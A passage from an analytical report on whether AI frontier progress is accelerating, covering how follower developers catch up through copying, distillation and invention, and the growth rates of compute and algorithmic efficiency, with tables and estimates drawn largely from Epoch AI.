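A perfect copier would spend one dollar for every $10.40 OpenAI spent, enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. Even if copying explains the whole difference between OpenAI and its followers Zhipu and MiniMax, it made Zhipu's budget go only 1.3 times as far and MiniMax's 2.4 times. MiniMax's figure is also doubtful, because much of its final training went into a video model, Hailuo. Without Hailuo, final training's share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%, close to Zhipu's, although Denain and Wu consider that figure a lower bound. They consider the evidence from three companies, with wide error bars, inconclusive.

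Copying also takes time. Even a developer that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains 3.5 points in that time. A developer that relies on copying can therefore settle a few months behind the frontier, but it would have nothing to copy once it drew level.

### Distillation

In distillation, a newer developer copies the behaviour of a finished model instead of the method that produced it. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar text. Distillation originally meant training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, but a rival developer usually sees only the finished text.

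Distillation takes little text. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Alibaba had pretrained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, over four thousand times as many. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission, and MiniMax's share alone may have been 100 billion tokens. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, those tokens would cost at most $2.5 million, less than 2% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

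Epoch AI reports the scores of R1 and its students on a US mathematics competition (AIME), an easier mathematics benchmark (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). R1 has many more parameters than the 37 billion it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
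| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student, with a fifth of R1's active parameters, nearly matched R1 on MATH but kept only about 70% of R1's score on the two harder tests, so MATH alone overstates how much of R1's ability it kept. The smallest student is weaker than its GPQA score suggests, since random guessing gets 25% on four-option questions.

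The measured saving varies just as much. Distilling R1 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given MATH score by a factor of at least a hundred, but the saving on GPQA was only several-fold. Epoch AI also estimates a several-fold saving for broad ability, based on evidence it describes as shoddy. That evidence includes Olmo 3, an open-weight model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The evidence also includes OpenAI's mini models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from and do only slightly worse on many tests. Reductions in tokens and parameters don't translate directly into reductions in compute, so "several-fold" is a rough guess.

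A student model trained only to imitate its teacher will not surpass it, because training pushes the student towards the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Training only on the teacher's correct answers loosens this limit a little. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. A developer that collects ten attempts at each problem will get at least one correct solution 97% of the time. If software can identify the correct solutions, the student can train on those alone and may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher. But if the teacher never succeeds, there are no correct solutions to select, and going further takes reinforcement learning. Lambert and Epoch AI both think broad reasoning ability usually requires reinforcement learning on a large scale, so a follower still has to build the equipment and pay for the compute.

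The teacher model's owner can also cut off access to its outputs by keeping its best models private or restricting who may use them. By the time a follower has trained on one model's outputs, the owner is usually working on the next model.

Outsiders find distillation hard to detect. One method, which compares the words and phrases that different models overuse, suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. The testing firm Andon Labs found that Zhipu's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Neither finding proves much, since any developer that trains on web pages will now pick up text written by other companies' models. When a newcomer's model scores high on popular benchmarks but low on tests of broad knowledge, distillation is a plausible explanation, though ordinary tuning to the benchmarks could produce the same pattern.

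### Original invention

DeepSeek is the newer developer best known for inventing its own methods. One of them, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model uses when it produces text. The model refers back to stored numbers for every earlier token, and on long documents these can fill a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of these numbers and expands it when needed, so the same chips can handle longer documents or more users.

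Its other well-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To know whether an attempt at a problem deserves encouragement, the developer needs a standard to compare it with. Earlier methods usually trained a second large model to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

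*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) ÷ standard deviation of *r*,

where *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i* and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training encourages it. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The developer no longer has to train or store the second model.

A shortage of compute can encourage this kind of work. A developer with few chips has good reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of compute, whereas a leader loses far more if an enormous training run fails. Moonshot reports that design changes and better data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The Decoder reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credits Moonshot's small, talented team with making up for much of its lack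 of compute.

Large developers still have the advantage in most respects. They can better afford the large experiments needed to find out whether an idea works at scale, and they can pay more for researchers. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also save proportionally more compute in bigger training runs, so the developers with the biggest runs benefit most. Epoch AI observes that modern language models, the scaling laws that predict their performance, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. That is partly because of who was working on language models at the time, but no newer developer has yet invented anything comparable to reasoning models.

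Good ideas don't remain an advantage for long either, especially when the inventor publishes them, as DeepSeek does, because the leaders read the papers too. This makes invention more important to the question of acceleration, because a small firm's method can raise the frontier without that firm ever reaching it. If a leader with ten times the small firm's compute adopts a method from it that doubles efficiency, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but both companies now have twice as much effective compute.

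### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that developers with much less compute than the leaders probably won't catch up. It argued that invention and replication help both sides, and may help the leaders more, so neither does much to narrow the relative gap. Distillation favours followers, but only several-fold, so a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should remain behind unless it gets more chips or makes a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

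To estimate how far behind that might be, suppose distillation saves a factor of four, and copying saves either nothing or one of the amounts calculated above for Zhipu and MiniMax. Suppose also that the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a round figure that makes a tenfold shortage equal to a one-year lag.

| Follower's savings that leaders don't share | Shortage that remains | Lag |
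|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 12 months |
| Distillation, 4 times | 2.5 times | 4.8 months |
| Distillation, 4 times, and copying, 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3.4 months |
| Distillation, 4 times, and copying, 2.4 times | 1.04 times | Less than a week |

The last row probably counts one saving twice, since MiniMax may have needed fewer experiments because it was distilling from Claude. The rows above it fit Epoch AI's measurements, which put the average lag at four months for open-weight models in early 2026 and seven months for Chinese ones since 2023. By this argument, followers should stay a fairly steady distance behind if the ratio of compute and the savings both stay about the same, so a lag of a few months is no evidence that they have overcome the shortage.

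Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed to contradict Epoch AI. Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and with "far, far fewer resources", and estimated the remaining lag at three to five months. He thinks distillation played at most a small part. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has often blamed distillation for China's progress, accepted that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. If Lambert and Ball are right, Moonshot got more from its own research than Epoch AI expected of a firm in its position.

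Broader and less familiar tests gave more support to Epoch AI's view. The Decoder reported that K3 came first in people's ratings of web-page design but solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while the best American models solved nearly 90%. In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models on cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* notes that a preliminary ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

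The October revision of the Artificial Analysis index supports the same conclusion. On the old version, the best open-weight developer was 3 points behind the leader. On the new one, whose tests are mostly private, the gap was 12 points, with Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 46. The two gaps aren't on the same scale, and harder tests can widen a gap even if the follower hadn't tuned its models to the old tests. But K3.1 Pro's results were very uneven. It had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, but little more than half the leading score on new tests of scientific work and expert knowledge. Epoch AI had predicted roughly this pattern, in which followers match the leaders in particular skills at much lower cost, but not in every skill.

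Meta's result on the revised index is harder for Epoch AI to explain. Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50, so Meta was no more than 4 points ahead of Moonshot despite its gigawatt data centre and tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI may be right to conclude that compute is the biggest single factor in who leads, but compute doesn't reliably predict how the other developers rank.

None of this is a clean test, because Moonshot's total compute isn't public and the real shortage may be smaller than tenfold. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and some have obtained restricted ones through smugglers, as Axios reports. They have also had fewer customers to serve than the American leaders, which leaves a larger share of their compute for training. If a firm has a tenth of a leader's total compute but uses twice as large a share of it for research, it has a fifth of the leader's research compute.

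### The developers that stayed behind

Most well-known attempts to catch up are successes, because developers that never come close get little attention. If twenty firms try to get within six months of the frontier and each has a 15% chance, about three will succeed. A reader who hears only about those three will conclude that catching up has become easy, even though about seventeen firms with similar plans failed.

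Several well-funded developers have stayed behind or fallen further behind. Mistral, a French firm that has hired from OpenAI, was within five months of the ECI trend in July 2024 and almost eighteen months behind it by February 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released its first model in 2026, and Lambert judged it strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. DeepSeek was about a month behind the frontier when it released R1 in January 2025. By April 2026 the US government's testers placed it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. When Artificial Analysis revised its index, the best models with weights then available to download came from DeepSeek and Zhipu and scored 32, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

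All of these firms could read the same papers and buy access to the same teachers as the successful ones. These routes evidently don't guarantee success, and a developer that gets close once may not stay there. The failures also weaken an argument for acceleration from section one, that several newcomers rising at about the same time must have had a common cause. Published methods, strong teachers and huge investment are common causes that could help some followers catch up without the frontier moving any faster.

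A fair count would start with every developer that had, say, $1 billion in funding on a given date and follow all of them, whatever became of them. Nobody seems to have published such a count. Even the list of eight companies in the previous section is selective, because each had come within about five months of the trend at some point.

### Anthropic, an entrant that reached the front

Anthropic is the only newer developer that has clearly moved from behind the leaders to the front. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, so it started with much of the knowledge that other newcomers have had to gain by hiring or work out themselves. It released its first Claude model in 2023, and by November 2026 its models led the Artificial Analysis index and were tied with OpenAI's for first on the ECI.

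Anthropic took longer to catch up than the one or two years people associate with newcomers, and it didn't do so by winning on every benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Google competed for the top reasoning scores in 2024 and 2025 while Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at programming. After the general release of its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025, Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue in little over a year. Revenue on that scale pays for compute, and Anthropic had become one of the biggest buyers of compute before it took the lead, so it isn't an example of a small firm overcoming a large shortage.

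Anthropic moves the frontier by definition when it sets a record, but it may contribute much less to the frontier's pace than its rise suggests. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the revised Artificial Analysis index by one point, so without Anthropic the top score would have been 57 instead of 58 if everything else had stayed the same. But Anthropic's absence would also have affected other developers. OpenAI might have spent less or released its models later without a strong competitor, or it might have advanced faster if the researchers who left to found Anthropic had stayed.

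### Which routes depend on the frontier

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped improving their models tomorrow, developers that relied on distillation would keep improving for a while and then level off near today's best models. Developers that replicated the leaders' methods would level off in about the same place once they had worked out what the leaders did, although they could still adopt new methods from university research. A developer that improved in either way has shown that today's frontier is easier to reach than it used to be, but it hasn't shown that anyone can go beyond it faster.

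A developer with enough chips or better ideas of its own could advance beyond the point the leaders had reached, so a rise based on either has some bearing on the frontier's future pace. If the rise came from compute, the newcomer's scores add little to what spending and chip counts already show. Invention is the more interesting case, and its importance depends on whether the leaders adopt the method and how much it saves them in large training runs. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain matters to the frontier only if the leaders hadn't already made an equivalent one.

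Followers can also slow the frontier down, because the faster they catch up, the less the leaders may be able to spend on moving ahead. Lambert argues in Interconnects that strong open-weight models reduce the profits that leaders can expect from their own models, which leaves the leaders less to reinvest and makes it harder for them to raise money. He doesn't expect this to stop Anthropic or OpenAI from being among the world's most valuable companies.

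## Checking whether computing power is growing faster

Of the possible drivers of lasting acceleration, compute is the easiest to check, because chip sales, power connections and building sites leave a public record. As before, effective compute *E* is physical compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*E* = *C* × *A*, and so log *E* = log *C* + log *A*.

On a logarithmic scale, the two growth rates therefore add. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, or 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 powers of ten.

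If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, then steady twelvefold growth a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from efficiency, gives a straight line. The line bends upward only if compute or efficiency starts to grow faster, and a small change would be hard to see. If compute growth rose from fourfold to fivefold a year, a frontier gaining 14 points a year would gain about 15. Doubling the frontier's pace, as happened around 2024, would take 144-fold growth in effective compute a year. If efficiency still grew threefold, compute would have to grow 48-fold, and no leading developer's total compute has grown nearly that fast.

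The two factors also affect each other. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that the largest pretraining runs will grow 15-fold between 2026 and 2028. Using a smaller fraction of the model's parameters for each token should double efficiency, bringing the total to 30-fold. But the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the text it ideally needs, so Nesov lowers the total to perhaps 20-fold.

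### How fast each kind of compute is growing

"AI compute" can mean several things that grow at different rates. Researchers usually count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the leading AI chip of 2023) that would have the same peak speed. The estimates below all come from Epoch AI. *Data Insights* provides the chip and agent figures, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides those for the world stock in 2025 and for OpenAI, and *AI data centers* provides the data-centre record.

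| Quantity | Period | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip compute sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Chip compute sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| World stock of AI compute | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |
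| OpenAI's total compute | 2024 and 2025 | About 4 times | 6 months |
| Largest training runs | Since 2020 | About 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |

Chip sales are the only series here in which growth clearly slowed. The entries in Epoch AI's sales data add up to about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later, when H100s made up four-fifths of the total. Buyers were switching to a much faster chip just as ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy, and that combination was unlikely to recur every year.

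Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Growth in the world's stock of computing power seems to have slowed too, from tripling in 2025 to 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026. The two figures use slightly different units, and steady sales growth after a surge would produce some slowing anyway. Suppose yearly sales start at 1 unit, grow sixfold once, and then grow 2.5-fold every year: 1, 6, 15, 37.5, 93.8. The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22, 59.5 and 153, so its growth falls from 7-fold to 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6. The stock's growth keeps slowing for years after sales growth becomes steady, because sales from the surge make up less and less of the stock.

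### Training runs and experiments

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. The largest run in its data is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so recent growth is uncertain. Nesov puts the largest run of 2026, probably Claude Mythos 5's at Anthropic, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be 2.6 times Grok 4's total in roughly a year, slower than the fivefold trend, but the figure is one outsider's speculative estimate.

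The size of the final training run has also become a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller run to OpenAI's focus on the stages after pretraining. GPT-5 still set a record on the ECI. While OpenAI's final run shrank, its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

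Grok 3, from the newer developer xAI, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used even more, but neither model set a record on the ECI. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This count can grow faster and faster even if the largest training runs grow at a constant rate, because more and more developers pass a fixed threshold that the leaders passed years earlier.

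The compute that goes into experiments is harder to measure. Denain and Wu warn that spending is an imperfect proxy, because chips sit idle more during experimentation, between experiments or after failed jobs, than during a final run. A developer's total compute isn't a good proxy either, because the share that goes to research can change. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. If research's share fell from two-thirds to half, for example, a fourfold rise in total compute would have meant only a threefold rise in research compute.

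### Compute for running models

The capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the stock of compute. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed and the connections between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Newer chips have also improved on both, and Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity accounts for this.

This growth could speed up progress at the frontier in ways that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is the same kind of work as answering a customer's request, so chips that generate text more efficiently let a developer run more attempts with the same peak computing power. However, the estimate covers only one year, and without a comparable figure for an earlier year, it shows fast growth but not acceleration. Epoch AI also expects the pace to slow.

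Developers also can't devote all of the new capacity to research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, so each hour of chip time a leading developer spends on research costs it more in lost sales.

### Moving compute into reinforcement learning

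A developer can quickly increase the compute used for one kind of training without buying more chips, by moving compute from other uses. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that in early 2025 the reinforcement-learning stage of a reasoning model typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning therefore took at most about 1% of the compute a leading developer could use on one model.

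Suppose a developer's training compute stays fixed and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it:

| Reinforcement learning's share | Its compute, compared with the start | Pretraining compute, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.91 |
| 50% | 50 times | 0.51 |
| 90% | 90 times | 0.10 |

The first step is worthwhile because it increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold while cutting pretraining compute by only a tenth. The last step cuts the remaining pretraining compute by four-fifths and less than doubles reinforcement learning compute, so a sensible developer would stop well before then.

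The total gain is also limited, because a share that starts at 1% can grow at most 100-fold. Moving the compute faster makes the gain come sooner but doesn't make it larger.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* described this limit in May 2025, when developers seemed to be increasing their reinforcement-learning compute tenfold every few months. Epoch AI expected reinforcement-learning compute to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then slow to the total's growth rate of about fourfold a year. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute, a fall in annual growth from a thousandfold to fourfold would slow progress from this source by four-fifths. Overall frontier progress would slow by less, because other sources of progress would continue.

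Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's benchmark results. Ord finds that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute to run the model. At that ratio, quadrupling reinforcement-learning compute helps only as much as doubling the compute used to answer. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to depend on longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer.

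A developer could raise this limit by shifting compute from experiments to final training runs, which take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. But developers find more efficient methods through experiments, so faster growth in training compute would mean smaller efficiency gains later.

Reinforcement learning should have neared its ceiling around mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's schedule. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because developers don't publish how they divide computing power between training stages. The best public models improved at a steady pace until June, but renewed gains from pretraining could have hidden a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

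### The balance between leaders and newer developers

In its September 2026 estimates, Epoch AI gives the compute that five American developers were using in December 2025, including what they rented:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 91% |
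| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 68% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 57% |
| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 35% |

Meta and xAI were therefore short of compute by a factor of two or three, though Meta may not have been short at all, since its interval overlaps OpenAI's. Many Chinese developers are short by a factor of ten.

The leaders are increasing their share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. A developer that starts with a tenth of OpenAI's compute and grows only as fast as the world would have a thirteenth after one year and an eighteenth after two. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the previous section's lag calculation, the developer would fall about another month and a half behind each year. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing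 faster than OpenAI's, about fourfold a year against threefold, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

One newer developer, xAI, has even become a supplier to a leader. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which it had built to catch up, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. xAI planned to replace it by expanding Colossus 2.

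The trend for Chinese developers is less clear. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute between the American and Chinese leaders had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had changed little. It expected American construction and export controls to widen the gap over the next few years. A Huawei-run data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Smuggling has offset some of this disadvantage. Trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of AI chips having entered China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

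The leading developers' compute can grow faster without any change in world growth if they take a rising share of the total, much as a rising share speeds up reinforcement learning. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold because the world's compute grew threefold and OpenAI's share of it rose by a third. This effect also has a limit. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the rest of the industry, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than chip production.

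### Money, chips and time

Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. If the leaders' compute growth fell from fourfold a year to that rate, a frontier gaining 14 ECI points a year would gain about 11 instead, again assuming that efficiency grows threefold a year. To avoid this slowdown, the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year to sustain the leaders' fourfold growth, even with better chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically by then.

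In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending will have to rely more on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

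Most of those lenders have some protection if Anthropic can't pay. Broadcom, which sells the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt, and that portion pays 5.75% interest or less. Investors in the riskiest $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back and which is repaid last, wanted 8.5%. Broadcom and Google also profit from selling to AI developers, so a slump in the industry would hurt Anthropic and its backers at the same time. Anthropic is also a favourable test case because its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months. A newer developer with small revenues would probably pay higher interest and might not find lenders at all.

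Chip production has physical limits too. Epoch AI found that the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, rather than in the processors themselves. Power has limited growth less so far. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven months, so the newest sites do about 40% more calculation per watt each year.

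Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027. If that third is measured on a logarithmic scale, losing it would cut fivefold yearly growth to about threefold, unless developers made up for it by using more chips at once.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, is less cautious. It extrapolated the growth in compute to 2030 and judged that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). The two positions are closer than they sound, because companies may be able to overcome every technical obstacle and still run short of money, and even constant spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

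### Reading new figures

Chip sales are an early indicator of changes at the frontier. Chips take one or two quarters to install, a training run might take three months, and Cloutier and colleagues estimated two release delays of about four and seven months. A change in chip sales therefore takes roughly ten to sixteen months to fully affect released models, so chips sold in late 2026 will mostly affect models released from late 2027 onwards.

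A single quarter is too noisy to show whether growth has sped up. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a pace equal to sixteenfold growth a year. But these shipments are only part of the market, and some of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips. Total chip compute would have to grow much faster than 2.5-fold a year, say 3.5-fold, for at least a year to suggest that the industry had sped up. Growth below twofold a year once Rubin chips were shipping in volume would point to a slowdown, because a lull between chip generations could no longer explain it.

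The leaders' own research compute is the more direct measure for the frontier. Growth of around fourfold a year would continue the recent trend, and a sustained rise to six- or eightfold would help accelerate progress. If the leaders' compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they will need a rising share of the world's compute to maintain that pace, which can't continue indefinitely.

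None of the available series shows faster growth in total compute from 2024 to 2026, although the frontier's pace on the ECI roughly doubled around the start of that period. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in power, tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and the long-run estimate for training runs shows no change in growth rate. The surge in chip sales in 2023 may have helped, since its effects would have reached released models in 2024, but it ended before the faster pace had lasted a year. The shift of compute into reinforcement learning fits the timing better, but it can't fully explain any newer acceleration. METR has ruled out training compute as the cause of the faster pace it found inside Anthropic, which leaves better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research as possible explanations.

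## Checking whether algorithms are improving faster

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because researchers can't count it directly, as they can chips. They have to infer it from how much compute developers needed to reach a given capability at different dates. Better training data and better training methods both count as efficiency gains, since both save compute. Published estimates of the improvement range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, which makes a change in the rate hard to detect.

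### Holding capability fixed

The usual method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. If the first model to reach that level took 10²⁵ FLOP and a model released two years later reached it with 10²⁴, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun measures algorithmic progress under controlled conditions. Entrants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach values the contest because every record is fully documented. But the contest doesn't capture gains that appear only in larger models, and entrants can tune their methods to its single target.

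Real models differ in size, data and purpose, so comparing them takes statistics. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been scored on predicting Wikipedia articles and other standard text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters *N* and its amount of training text *D*, and let both count for more each year:

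error = *A*/(*N*e^(*gt*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*ht*))^β.

Here *t* is time in years, *g* and *h* are the yearly rates at which parameters and text become more useful, and the other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so efficiency grows at the rate *g* + *h*. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives this range, rounded to twofold to sixfold.

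The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Epoch AI accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a speed-up by comparing rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

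### Larger estimates from newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with the combined benchmark score that became the ECI. They modelled capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

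This result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold progress per year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, came closer to measuring a newer developer's experience. Writing for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the least training compute needed to reach each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. But estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and no trend was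 based on more than eight models. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

One objection is that the fastest declines in required compute may start from inefficient models. If a developer uses far more compute than necessary to reach a capability level, the next developer to get there will appear to have made a great algorithmic advance. Leaving out two suspected cases, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, lowered Scher's weighted average to 44-fold but didn't change the median. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. Scher deliberately includes distilled models, which makes sense for measuring how little compute followers need to reach an old level but overstates how much improved methods help the leaders.

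Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed about threefold a year to algorithms, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and using only open-weight models to limit the effect of competition on prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to the 2024 estimate and to Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because running models and training them can get cheaper at different rates.

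### Gains that appear only at large scale

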